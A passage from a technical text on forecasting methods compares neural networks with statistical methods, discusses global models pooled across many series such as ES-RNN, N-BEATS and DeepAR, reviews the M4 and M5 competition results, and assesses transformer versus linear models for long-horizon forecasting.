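| Theta | 10.89 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Average of three exponential smoothing methods | 10.97 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
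| Damped-trend smoothing | 11.02 | 0.92 | 2.1 |
| Bayesian network, recursive | 12.09 | 0.93 | 142 |
| Exponential smoothing with linear trend | 11.51 | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| Standard network, recursive | 12.29 | 0.96 | 246 |
| Exponential smoothing without trend | 11.26 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Standard network, one per month ahead | 12.77 | 1.01 | 4,007 |
| Naive 2 | 12.77 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Standard network, 18 outputs | 13.49 | 1.08 | 439 |

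The best statistical methods beat every network on both sMAPE and MASE. The gap was clear on sMAPE, where even exponential smoothing without a trend beat the Bayesian network. But on MASE, the Bayesian network was only about 4% behind ARIMA and beat two of the exponential smoothing methods. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that statistical methods "dominated" machine learning on both measures and at every horizon, but this is true only of the best statistical methods.

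The network with 18 outputs did worse than Naive 2. With five lags and 11 hidden units, such a network has 282 weights, and it has fewer training examples because each example needs 18 later values as targets. The multi-output methods that did best for Ben Taieb and colleagues were not neural networks.

Computing time matters mainly to a business with a great many products. The recursive standard network took about 145 times as long as Theta and was less accurate. Training a separate network for each month ahead took 16 times as long as the recursive network and was even less accurate.

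Overfitting explains at least part of the networks' poor forecasts. The standard network fitted the past data more closely than ARIMA did, with a normalised squared error of 2.11 against 2.59, but its forecasts one month ahead were less accurate, with an sMAPE of 8.39 against 7.19. Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge that their only rule for stopping training was a limit of 500 iterations. Early stopping might have narrowed the gap in forecast accuracy.

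The study is a weaker test of recurrent networks. Because these were slow to train, Makridakis and colleagues used three inputs and six recurrent units for every series. Their simple recurrent network had only linear activation functions, so it could not represent nonlinear relationships. Their LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps, would have at least 199 weights in its standard form, more than the number of observations in any series. It fitted the historical data closely, but its sMAPE one month ahead was 11.67, worse than that of Naive 2.

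### Why the journals and the competitions disagree

Kourentzes and Crone found that networks beat the benchmarks in 70% of the 126 papers they surveyed. They then kept only papers with a valid evaluation and either rolling origins or more than ten series. Fourteen papers remained, and networks did better in nine of them (64%).

Nine wins out of 14 is weak evidence. If networks and their rivals were equally good, networks would still win nine or more times about 21% of the time by chance. The papers were not fully independent either, since Hill and colleagues used the same competition data as Nelson and colleagues. Two others forecast companies' quarterly earnings and reached opposite conclusions. Some of the wins also mean little for a practitioner. Kotsialos and colleagues found networks slightly more accurate for sales, but still recommended exponential smoothing because it is simpler.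 Jursa and Rohrig's network for wind power beat a nearest-neighbour search, which is not one of the usual statistical baselines.

Publication bias is one explanation for the 70%. If networks really won half of all comparisons, journals could produce that figure by publishing favourable results only 2.3 times as often as unfavourable ones. Stricter screening cannot correct this, because it cannot recover unpublished results. Small studies make the bias easier to produce, since their results vary more by chance. Half of the papers used two series or fewer, only three clearly stated that they used rolling origins, and only ten reported training a network from several random starting points. On the airline data, Faraway and Chatfield could have reported either a win or a loss against ARIMA, depending on the starting weights or the forecast origin. Chance is as likely to produce losses as wins,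 so it cannot explain a literature made up mostly of wins unless authors or journals also selected which results to report.

Weak baselines can produce the same pattern without any selection. Twelve of the papers had no benchmark other than another network, and only five included a random walk. In the M3 competition, Balkin and Ord's network beat Naive 2 and two exponential smoothing methods but lost to damped-trend smoothing and Theta. An article that compared it with only the three methods it beat would have counted as a success for networks.

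This objection applies less to Hill and colleagues, who compared networks with six statistical methods applied by experts. But statistical methods have improved since then. ARIMA's average error on monthly data was 17.9% in the 1982 competition and 11.3% in the 2018 study. Makridakis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to better automatic model selection. The two figures come from different series, so they give only a rough idea of the improvement.

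Short series are a good explanation for why local networks so often failed to beat the best baselines. Hill and colleagues' networks outperformed statistical methods on monthly and quarterly data but not on annual data, which usually have fewer observations. More data is not always enough, though, since a linear autoregression was the best single method on Stock and Watson's decades of monthly data. The success of echo state networks on short series in NN3 is harder to reconcile with this explanation, but these networks have far fewer weights to fit than their size suggests.

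Defenders of networks can also blame poor implementation. *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2011) points to estimation problems that come with flexible models, such as training that fails to converge. Implementation clearly affects accuracy on a given set of series. Makridakis and colleagues' radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond to inputs near a central point, had an sMAPE of 9.57 one month ahead, while the same type of network had scored 15.79 on the same series in the earlier experiment they were extending. That difference is larger than the gap between their standard network and any of the statistical methods.

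However, poor implementation does not seem to have changed how often networks outperformed statistical methods overall. In the 1995 review by Adya and Collopy, networks did better in three of the five valid comparisons with a good implementation (60%) and in 13 of the 22 with a flawed one (59%). Five studies are too few to rule out an effect, but publication bias and weak baselines explain the journals' results better.

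### The objection that each network saw only one series

The 2018 results concern networks that were each trained on a single short series, without using the other 1,044 series in the collection. A short series has enough data to estimate the few parameters of exponential smoothing, but not enough for a network with 78 weights.

Training one network on all the series could greatly reduce the error that comes from estimating its weights. Even if every series had only the minimum length, the 1,045 series would supply more than 60,000 training examples with five lags. By the rough rule that each free weight adds 1/n of the noise variance to the squared error, 78 weights would then add about 0.1%, compared with at least 64% for the longest single series. The rule is too optimistic here because series from the same economy are not independent, and the network gains only if they share patterns.

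Makridakis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They warned that longer series might give different results, and suggested grouping similar series and developing machine-learning methods for each group. *The M4 Competition* reports that a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a network trained across many series was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark combination. But someone with one short monthly series and no related data cannot train a network this way. The 2018 comparison is still relevant to a network fitted to that series alone, and Theta or damped-trend smoothing is the safer choice.

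## Training one network on many series

A retailer with 500 products and 40 months of sales for each has 20,000 observations, but a local model, which is fitted to one product, uses only 40 of them. Fitting a separate five-parameter model to every product means estimating 2,500 parameters. A single network for all the products, with 12 lags and 32 hidden units, has only 449.

### What pooling changes

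To train a global model, the forecaster cuts every series into examples, each made up of some lagged values and the value that followed them, and pools them into one training set. With 12 lags, a product with 40 observations supplies 28 examples, so 500 products supply 14,000. As a rough rule, estimating k parameters from n data points adds k/n of the noise variance to the squared error. Each local model has 5 parameters and 40 observations, so it adds 5/40, or 0.125, of the noise variance. The network has 449 parameters and adds 449/14,000, or 0.032.

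The network may have more bias than the local models, because it uses one function for every product. In this example, it still forecasts better if its squared bias exceeds theirs by less than about 0.09 times the noise variance. Its bias may even be lower if the products share a curved pattern that a five-parameter local model cannot fit.

The same rule shows how many series pooling needs. Suppose K series have n examples each, a local model has L parameters and the global model has G weights. The global model has the smaller estimation variance when

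G/(K·n) < L/n,  that is, when K > G/L

The number of series a pooled network needs does not depend on their length. The 449-weight network needs about 90 series, and one with 50,000 weights would need 10,000, although early stopping and weight penalties reduce that number. Length does affect how much pooling can improve the forecasts. With 4,000 observations per product, the local models would add error equal to only 0.00125 of the noise variance, so pooling could barely reduce the error.

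### Why the series need not be alike

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, argue that pooling can help even when the series do not resemble one another, contrary to what forecasters had long assumed. Their argument covers both what a global model can represent and how well it generalises.

A local method fits different parameters to each series, but it always gives the same forecast for the same history. A single function that maps each history to its forecast can therefore reproduce the method's forecasts for a whole collection of series. For example, a local method might continue 5, 10, 20 with 40 and 0, 10, 20 with 30. One function of three values can do both because the histories differ. This does not hold for regression in general. If the only input is the temperature, no single function can predict both ice cream sales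 and umbrella sales, because the same temperature needs two different answers.

However, global models tend to need more lags than local ones. In the example, a function that used only the last two values would receive 10, 20 both times and have to give the same forecast.

The second part of the argument is a bound on overfitting. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, the K series are independent, and each is worth N independent observations. If a global method chooses its forecasting function from a set of |J| candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

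average future error < average past error + √( (ln|J| + ln(2/δ)) / (2NK) )

For local models, the product |H₁|·|H₂|·…·|H_K| replaces |J|, because the forecaster makes a separate choice for every series. Choosing among three candidates for each of 500 series allows 3⁵⁰⁰ combinations. The complexity of the local approach grows with the number of series, while that of a global model stays fixed. If both fit the history equally well, the global model can be as complex as all the local models together and still have an equally good bound. The formula does not require the series to follow the same process.

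The bound is too loose to predict the actual error. If each parameter is a 64-bit number and all 40 observations count as independent, the bound for the retailer's local models allows the future error to be up to 1.67 above the past error, even though the error cannot exceed 1. For the 449-weight network, it allows a gap of up to 0.71. The bound is useful only for comparing methods, and a better bound does not guarantee better forecasts. The independence assumption is also doubtful for a retailer, because a holiday or a recession affects most products at once. Some global function can match the local forecasts, but training may not find it.

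The bound also applies to the average error over the collection. For a single series, a local model has a better bound than a global model with the same candidate functions, because it only has to fit that series.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman support the argument with experiments on deliberately simple models. They fitted one linear regression with 25 lags to all 617 monthly series from the first M competition. It forecast better than automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta fitted to each series, although it had only 25 coefficients and the ARIMA models had about 1,600 in total. Adding a 13th lag improved accuracy by almost 30%, which is consistent with the importance of lags 1, 12 and 13 in the airline data. They report the test error for every number of lags, but a forecaster would have had to choose the number without seeing those errors. On M3's monthly series, the global linear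 model was much less accurate than the local methods, but a global network with five layers came close to them.

In another experiment, splitting M4's monthly series into ten random groups and fitting a linear model to each gave better forecasts than fitting one linear model to all of them. The series within a random group are no more alike than those in the whole collection, so the improvement must have come from the extra flexibility of using ten models. Across several competitions' data, the local methods also fitted the history more closely than the global ones but lost more accuracy on new observations, which is consistent with overfitting.

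### ES-RNN: a smoothing model for each series and a shared network

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes the model that won the M4 competition, usually called ES-RNN. It gives each series its own exponential smoothing model and leaves the trend to a recurrent network that all the series share. For monthly data, the smoothing part keeps a level ℓ and twelve seasonal factors s:

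ℓ(t) = α·y(t)/s(t) + (1 − α)·ℓ(t − 1)

s(t + 12) = β·y(t)/ℓ(t) + (1 − β)·s(t)

The model divides the recent values by the latest level and by their seasonal factors, which brings them close to 1 whatever the size of the series. It takes logarithms to limit the effect of outliers and passes the result x to the network, along with the series' domain, such as finance or demography. The network has one output for each step ahead, and the model reverses the preparation to get the forecast:

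ŷ(T + k) = exp( NNₖ(x) ) · ℓ(T) · s(T + k)

If the level is 200, next January's factor is 1.2 and the network's output is 0.05, the forecast is 1.051 × 200 × 1.2, or about 252.

Gradient descent adjusts the smoothing parameters, the initial seasonal factors and the network's weights together to reduce the forecast error. In ordinary seasonal adjustment, a separate program fixes the factors before training begins, for a purpose other than reducing this error. A monthly series has 14 parameters of its own, so M4's 48,000 monthly series add 672,000 local parameters to the shared weights.

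Smyl kept this local part because purely global networks had disappointed him. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) write in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that networks trained across many series "average their responses too much". The M4 data also had no dates, so a network could not identify the month it was forecasting, and seasonal patterns differed between series.

Working in logarithms made the forecasts too high on average, so Smyl used a training error that penalised high forecasts slightly more than low ones. Smyl also penalised levels that fluctuated too much, because the network otherwise fitted spurious seasonal patterns. Smyl doubts that the model would have won without this penalty. Each final forecast was the average of forecasts from the last few epochs of six to nine training runs.

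### N-BEATS: blocks that pass on what they cannot explain

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, set out to show that a network could do without the smoothing equations. N-BEATS is a feed-forward network made up of a long chain of blocks. Each block receives a window of past values and produces a forecast and a *backcast*, its reconstruction of the window it received. The next block receives only the part that the backcast missed, and the final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts:

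x₍ⱼ₊₁₎ = xⱼ − x̂ⱼ

ŷ = ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷ_B

For example, the window 105, 105, 125, 125 is a rising line plus an alternating pattern. The first block might reconstruct the line as 100, 110, 120, 130 and forecast 140, 150. It passes the remainder of the window, 5, −5, 5, −5, to the second block, which continues the alternation and forecasts 5, −5. The sum of the two forecasts is 145, 145.

Inside each block, four layers of ReLU units turn the window into a few coefficients. The block multiplies these coefficients by a set of basic shapes and adds up the results to form the backcast and the forecast. In the generic version, the network learns the shapes. In the interpretable version, the first group of blocks can use only low-degree polynomials, which follow a trend, and the second can use only sines and cosines, which follow a seasonal cycle, so a user can plot the two parts of the forecast separately.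 This restriction barely reduced accuracy on M4.

All series share the same weights, and the network's only information about a particular series is its recent values. Under Montero-Manso and Hyndman's first result, this arrangement is possible in principle. The published forecasts are the medians of forecasts from 180 networks, which differ in their random starting weights, the error measure used to train them, and the length of their input window, which ranges from two to seven times the forecast horizon.

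### DeepAR: a shared network that outputs a distribution

A retailer deciding how much stock to hold needs to know how high demand might go as well as its most likely value. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, therefore trained a shared recurrent network to output a probability distribution. At each step, it updates its memory h from the previous memory, the previous value and any known inputs u, such as the price or the week of the year:

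h(t) = LSTM( h(t − 1), y(t − 1), u(t) )

The network uses h(t) to compute the parameters of a distribution for y(t). For sales counts, this is a *negative binomial* distribution, which covers whole numbers from zero upwards and has mean μ and variance μ + a·μ². The network outputs both μ and a. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed values as probable as possible under these distributions.

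To forecast, DeepAR draws a random value from the distribution for the first step, feeds it back in as if it were observed, draws a value for the second step, and so on to the horizon. Repeating this 200 times gives 200 possible futures, from which the forecaster can read off the median or the 90th percentile for any week, or for total sales over several weeks. Feeding back random draws also avoids the bias that ordinary recursive forecasts get from putting averages through a nonlinear function.

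Amazon's products differ widely in sales, and most sell very little. DeepAR divides each product's past values by one plus their average and reverses this scaling at the output. During training, it picks examples from best-selling products more often, since uniform sampling would rarely include them. The table shows the average of the errors for the median and the 90th percentile, divided by the average error of the best previously published method. The plain network is a similar recurrent network without the scaling or weighted sampling.

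| Data | Series | Exponential smoothing | Plain network | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, monthly | 1,046 | 1.23 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Amazon sample, weekly | 39,700 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Amazon, weekly | 534,884 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

On the Amazon sample, the plain network did worse than exponential smoothing even though it was trained on nearly 40,000 series. Pooling alone was not enough when the series varied so much in scale. On the car parts, whose sales vary less in scale, the two changes made little difference. DeepAR can also forecast a product with no sales history from its category and the calendar, which no local model can do. The Amazon results come from a single forecast origin, in September 2014.

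### The M4 competition

Entrants in M4 forecast 100,000 series, from hourly to yearly, with no explanatory variables. The organisers ranked the entries by the *overall weighted average* (OWA), which divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive 2 and averages the two ratios, so Naive 2 scores 1. The table shows leading entries of several kinds and the later scores of N-BEATS.

| Method | sMAPE | OWA |
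|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, both versions combined (after the competition) | 11.135 | 0.795 |
| N-BEATS, generic (after the competition) | 11.168 | 0.797 |
| ES-RNN, first place | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| Statistical methods weighted by boosted trees, second place | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| Weighted combination of statistical methods, third place | 11.845 | 0.841 |
| Best single-category statistical entry | 11.986 | 0.861 |
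| Best pure machine-learning entry | 12.894 | 0.915 |

ES-RNN's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than that of the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods. That margin was large by the standards of the earlier competitions, but the benchmark was not the most accurate statistical method. ES-RNN's margin over the third-placed combination was 4%. According to *The M4 Competition*, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods.

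None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the benchmark, and only one beat Naive 2. They ranked 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th among 60 entries. N-BEATS is a strong counterexample to the view that networks need help from statistical methods, which many readers took these results to further support. Its generic version has no smoothing equations, seasonal adjustment or scaling, and its OWA was 3% below the winner's. Oreshkin and colleagues also report better results than the leading published methods on M3 and on a collection of tourism series.

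N-BEATS had an advantage over the entrants because its designers worked after the outcomes and the winning methods were public. They tuned it on the last part of each training series rather than the test data, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Its score also comes from a combination of many networks, so the score does not show how well a single network would have done.

The top two entries both learned across series. ES-RNN used one network for many series, and the runner-up trained boosted trees on many series to set the weight of each statistical method.

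### M5: nonlinear but not neural

The next competition, M5, used daily sales from Walmart. Its 42,840 series covered 3,049 products in ten stores, along with totals for departments, stores and states (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants received more than five years of history, plus prices, promotions and a calendar of events, and had to forecast the next 28 days. Many products sold nothing on most days, which makes their sales difficult to forecast with conventional methods.

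The winner averaged several models built from *gradient-boosted trees*. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about its inputs, such as whether last week's sales exceeded ten and whether the price has fallen, and outputs a constant for each combination of answers. Boosting adds small trees one at a time and trains each on the errors that the previous ones left. Almost all of the top 50 entries used LightGBM, a software library for boosted trees. The best entries improved on the exponential smoothing benchmark by around 20%.

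The results of the M5 competition support nonlinear global models in general more than they support neural networks. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) presents M5 as a victory for machine learning, particularly boosted trees and neural networks, over methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. But boosted trees are highly nonlinear and learn from many series at once without any hidden units. They can also produce output distributions. In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and Torkkola adapted the winning M5 method to do this and, in preliminary experiments, found it highly competitive in a parallel contest on uncertainty.

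M5 does not isolate the value of nonlinearity either. The benchmark fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and ignored prices and events, so part of the 20% comes from using more information. The series were also closely related, unlike most of M4's. On M3's monthly series, where the only inputs were past values, Montero-Manso and Hyndman's boosted trees did worse than their global linear regression, though the trees had almost entirely default settings.

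### Combinations of networks and their cost

Some of the researchers behind the unfavourable 2018 study later extended it in *Statistical, machine learning and deep learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023). They first added newer, deep networks to the earlier comparison and then expanded it to all 3,003 M3 series. Combinations of deep networks forecast better than most of the standard statistical and machine-learning methods, especially on monthly series and at long horizons. This considerably revises the 2018 conclusion, but the advantage was for combinations of networks, and some standard methods still matched or beat them.

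The improvement took much more computing time. Training one N-BEATS network on M4 took between half an hour and two hours on a graphics processor, so all 180 would take between 90 and 360 hours, or 3 to 13 seconds per series. A single global network can take much less time. DeepAR took about ten hours to train on and forecast more than 500,000 Amazon products, or less than a tenth of a second each. For a large retailer, computing time may therefore be less of an obstacle to using a global network than to using a large combination.

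Recent comparisons do not always settle this question. In February 2026, Häußer still used ES-RNN as the advanced benchmark for M4, but took its forecasts from the published competition results and so could not compare its computing time with that of the other methods. On the 2026 marketplace data, DeepAR beat a simple weighted average by 6%, which is useful but well short of the best results in M5.

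### What the labels "statistical" and "machine learning" hide

M4's organisers sorted the entries into statistical, machine-learning and hybrid methods and drew conclusions about each class. In *On the classification of ML and statistical forecasting methods*, Januschowski, Callot and colleagues (2019) object that this division is "probably of a tribal nature", does not reflect fundamental differences between the methods, and makes it harder to learn why a method works.

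The evidence from pooling suggests that labelling a method "statistical" or "machine learning" is less informative than saying whether it is local or global, whether it is linear, and what inputs it receives. A linear regression fitted to 617 series at once is a standard statistical technique, yet it shares the main advantage of DeepAR and N-BEATS, learning from many series, which a small network fitted to one series lacks. N-BEATS also soon showed that pure networks could suit M4, despite the poor results of six "pure" entries. Makridakis and Petropoulos, in their concluding article on *The M4 Competition*, call the distinction "artificial" and hope that it will disappear.

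### When pooling fails

Pooling can fail badly when the series behave in opposite ways. Suppose that in half of a collection each change tends to continue, and in the other half it tends to reverse:

z(t) = 0.5·z(t − 1) + e(t)  or  z(t) = −0.5·z(t − 1) + e(t)

In this example, changes tend to continue in some series and reverse in others, so a global linear model with one lag has a coefficient close to zero and forecasts almost no change for any series. This adds a third of the noise variance to its squared error, however many series it trains on. A local model with 40 observations would add only about a fortieth. A global network could do better by using more lags to distinguish the two kinds of series, but this would require a nonlinear function and enough series to learn it.

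Such a failure usually shows up in the training error. If the global model fits the history much worse than simple local models do, it is probably too rigid for the collection. Its forecasts may also look too similar across series, as Smyl noticed in purely global networks. Another sign is that accuracy improves a lot when the forecaster groups the series or gives the network each series' type as an input. Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested this by pooling all of M4, from hourly to yearly data, with 12 lags. The table shows the MASE of one-step-ahead forecasts.

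| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Global network with added features of each series | 0.760 |
| ARIMA, local | 0.762 |
| Separate global network for each frequency | 0.763 |
| Exponential smoothing, local | 0.764 |
| Theta, local | 0.775 |
| Global network | 0.815 |
| Separate global linear model for each frequency | 0.856 |
| Global linear model | 0.928 |

Without any information about the kind of series, both global models were less accurate than all three local methods. Adding features, including the frequency, lowered the network's error by 7%, and the remaining gap of 0.002 with ARIMA is too small to matter. The series in a collection therefore need not be alike, but the network must have enough information to tell them apart.

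Differences in scale also cause failures. If one series is 100 times larger than another and equally variable in percentage terms, its squared errors count 10,000 times as much in training. The network then fits the large series well and the small ones poorly, which the forecaster can detect by comparing errors across series of different sizes. Scaling each series fixes this but discards its level. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's tests on several collections, scaling lowered the average MASE by 5% but raised the mean absolute error in the original units by 2%. Giving the network the scale as an extra input preserved the improvement in MASE and eliminated the increase in absolute error.

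A global model has less to learn from when the collection contains few series. On two of the smaller collections that Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested, with 72 and 107 series, the global linear model beat only two of the three local methods. A large total number of observations does not guarantee success either: 38 homes in Erbil supplied nearly 70,000 daily observations, but networks had no consistent advantage over local exponential smoothing. A training error far below the validation error would suggest overfitting, and the remedy would be a smaller network or more series.

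A global model can be accurate on average and still forecast some groups of series poorly. Monthly, quarterly and yearly series made up 95% of the M4 competition, and Smyl, whose model won, concentrated on them. The model's daily and weekly forecasts were poor, and later work confirmed this weakness. The smoothing parameters were still adjusting when training stopped, and tripling their learning rate made the forecasts as accurate as those of the best benchmarks. Forecasters can find such problems before using the forecasts by comparing the global model with a local baseline separately for each frequency, size and product group.

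## Choosing an architecture for long horizons

Since about 2020, researchers have argued over whether the *transformer*, the network design behind large language models, suits forecasting hundreds of steps ahead. In 2022, a single layer of linear weights matched or beat the leading transformer forecasters. The dispute that followed is a good case for judging what an elaborate architecture adds.

### Attention

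A transformer first turns its input into *tokens*, lists of numbers that each represent a piece of the data, such as one hour's readings. *Attention* then computes, for each token, a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Three learned matrices turn token i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a content vector vᵢ, and the output is

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·vⱼ,  where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

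Here d is the length of a key. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and the largest go to the tokens whose keys best match the query.

Attention can average what followed the past moments that most resemble the present, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains. For example, the series 2, 1, −2, −1, 2 repeats every four steps, so the next value is 1. Suppose the query is the latest value, 2, the keys are the four earlier values, and each v is the value that followed its key: 1, −2, −1 and 2. The products q·k are 4, 2, −4 and −2, which give weights of 0.879, 0.119, 0.000 and 0.002 and a forecast of 0.64. If training doubled the products, the forecast would be 0.95. Attention's weights change with the input, unlike those in a linear autoregression, which are fixed for each lag.

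Attention has two drawbacks for long series. It needs a weight for every pair of tokens, so a window of 720 hourly tokens needs 518,400 weights. It also ignores order, because a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Transformers therefore add information about position to each token.

### The long-horizon benchmark

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed Informer to forecast much further ahead than the 48 steps or fewer that were then usual. It computes full attention only for queries whose attention weights are far from uniform, so computation grows with window length L as about L·log L instead of L². It outputs the whole horizon at once instead of feeding forecasts back in. Autoformer (2021) separates trend from seasonality inside the network and compares stretches of the series instead of single points, according to *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using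 A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024). FEDformer (2022) does much of this in the frequency domain.

These papers and their successors share a common test, forecasting 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead on up to nine public data sets. The largest are Traffic, with hourly readings from 862 road sensors, and Electricity, with hourly consumption by 321 clients. Weather has 21 measurements taken every ten minutes, and four ETT sets record the oil temperature and load of electrical transformers. Exchange-Rate has eight daily currency series, and ILI has weekly data on influenza-like illness, which are forecast only 24 to 60 weeks ahead. The usual score is the mean squared error after standardising each series, so always forecasting the historical mean would score about 1 if the series kept the same mean and variance.

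A horizon of 720 steps covers a month on Traffic, five days on Weather and nearly three years of trading days on Exchange-Rate. The Exchange-Rate record contains only ten non-overlapping periods of that length, so results at this horizon are weak evidence for any model.

### A single linear layer

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, noticed that the non-transformer rivals in the earlier papers all forecast recursively. The transformers' advantage might therefore have come from direct output rather than attention. To test this, they used the simplest possible direct forecaster:

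ŷ(T + k) = wₖ₁·y(T) + wₖ₂·y(T − 1) + … + wₖ_L·y(T − L + 1),  for k = 1, …, H

Each step k has its own L weights, which all the series in a data set share. The variant DLinear splits the window into a moving average and a remainder and fits a linear layer to each. NLinear subtracts the window's last value before the linear layer and adds it back afterwards.

For forecasts 96 steps ahead on the Traffic dataset, the plain linear model had an error of 0.410, compared with 0.587 for FEDformer, 0.613 for Autoformer and 0.719 for Informer. Across the benchmark, the best linear model usually had an error 20 to 50% below FEDformer's. On Exchange-Rate, even the naive forecast beat the transformers.

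Zeng and colleagues report that linear models won "in all cases", but they count the best of three variants, picked after seeing the test errors. At 720 steps on the hourly dataset ETTh2, the plain linear model had an error of 0.698 and DLinear 0.605, both worse than FEDformer's 0.463. Of the three variants, only NLinear did better than FEDformer, with 0.394. The linear models also received 336 past values, while the transformers received 96. When the plain linear model was limited to 96 values on ETTh1, the other hourly ETT dataset, FEDformer beat it at all four horizons.

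However, the unequal windows are not the main reason the linear models did better. When Zeng and colleagues lengthened the input window from 24 to 720 steps on Traffic and Electricity, the linear models' errors fell considerably, while the transformers' errors stayed level or rose. When they shuffled the values within each input window on ETTh1, the linear model's error rose by 81% but Informer's rose by only 2%, so Informer made almost no use of the order of its inputs.

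"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" provides weaker evidence against attention itself. It simplifies Informer step by step until only a linear layer is left. At 96 steps on Exchange-Rate, replacing attention with linear layers raised the error from 0.847 to 1.003. Removing other components then reduced it to 0.173.

### Why the linear model does well

Most of the benchmark's series have stable cycles, and a few fixed weights can continue a cycle exactly. Any wave with frequency ω satisfies

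y(t) = 2cos(ω)·y(t − 1) − y(t − 2)

whatever its height or starting point. *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting* generalises this to sums of waves and trends. Slides for the paper from Bosch (2026) use the example 0.01t² + sin t, for which five past values are enough. A linear model that forecasts this series perfectly also forecasts any other mixture of a parabola and a wave of the same frequency. The model's weaknesses follow from the same argument. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models struggle with series that have no cycle, and with data sets whose series have different periods.

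Long windows help when a series is noisy. Suppose a daily pattern repeats exactly apart from independent noise with variance σ². Forecasting from yesterday's value at the same hour adds σ² to the squared error, but averaging the values at that hour over 14 days adds only σ²/14. A window of 336 hours covers those two weeks. A window of 96 hours doesn't reach last week's value, and a window of 96 ten-minute steps covers less than a day. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, add that a global model also uses the window to identify which kind of process produced the series.

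The linear model has few weights relative to the amount of training data. With a window of 336, it needs 336 weights for each step ahead, and the Traffic training set has about ten million windows to fit them. Those windows overlap heavily, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent examples, but estimation error should still be small. For a window of 96 and a horizon of 720, DLinear has about 140,000 weights, compared with 14 million for Informer and 21 million for FEDformer.

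Direct forecasting helps explain why both linear models and transformers beat older recursive methods, but not why linear models beat Informer and its successors, which also forecast directly.

### Linear variants that are nearly the same model

DLinear and NLinear soon had competitors such as RLinear, which adds reversible instance normalisation, and FITS, which works on frequencies. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that most of these differences are superficial. Write x for the window and D for the matrix that takes its moving average. DLinear applies one matrix, B, to the remainder and another, C, to the average:

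B(x − Dx) + CDx = (B − BD + CD)x

The right-hand side is a single matrix times x, so the plain linear model can reproduce any DLinear forecast. DLinear can also reproduce any forecast from the plain linear model, by setting B = C. FITS is equivalent too if it keeps all frequencies and the window is at least about as long as the horizon.

NLinear differs slightly because its weights for each step ahead must add up to 1. If every value in the window rises by 10, the forecast also rises by 10. This helps when a series drifts to a new level. RLinear has the same constraint, and its constant term grows with the window's standard deviation.

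Yet at 720 steps on Exchange-Rate, Zeng and colleagues reported an error of 0.964 for the plain model and 0.643 for DLinear. Since the two can represent the same functions, the gap must come from training. Gradient descent is unnecessary for either model because least squares gives the best-fitting weights in one formula. Toner and Darlow found that this solution forecast better than the trained variants in 72% of their test settings.

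### PatchTST and iTransformer

Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, replied with PatchTST, a transformer that uses segments of a series as tokens. It cuts a window of 336 values into 42 overlapping patches of 16, each starting 8 steps after the previous one. This reduces the number of attention weights 64-fold, from 336² to 42², and training on the Traffic dataset was 22 times faster. PatchTST also forecasts each series, or *channel*, from its own past, using the same parameters for every channel. Earlier transformers combined the readings of all 862 road sensors for an hour into one token.

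The table shows mean squared errors averaged over the four horizons. The NLinear figures come from Zeng and colleagues, and the others from Nie and colleagues, who used the best of six window lengths for the three older transformers.

| Data | Informer | Autoformer | FEDformer | DLinear | NLinear | PatchTST, window 336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.329 | 0.214 | 0.207 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.162 |
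| Traffic | 0.778 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.434 | 0.433 | 0.396 |
| Weather | 0.568 | 0.335 | 0.310 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| ETTh1 | 1.033 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.413 | 0.417 |
| ETTh2 | 3.303 | 0.422 | 0.388 | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.331 |
| ETTm1 | 0.872 | 0.515 | 0.382 | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.352 |
| ETTm2 | 1.305 | 0.310 | 0.292 | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| ILI | 4.846 | 2.819 | 2.597 | 2.169 | 1.731 | 1.539 |

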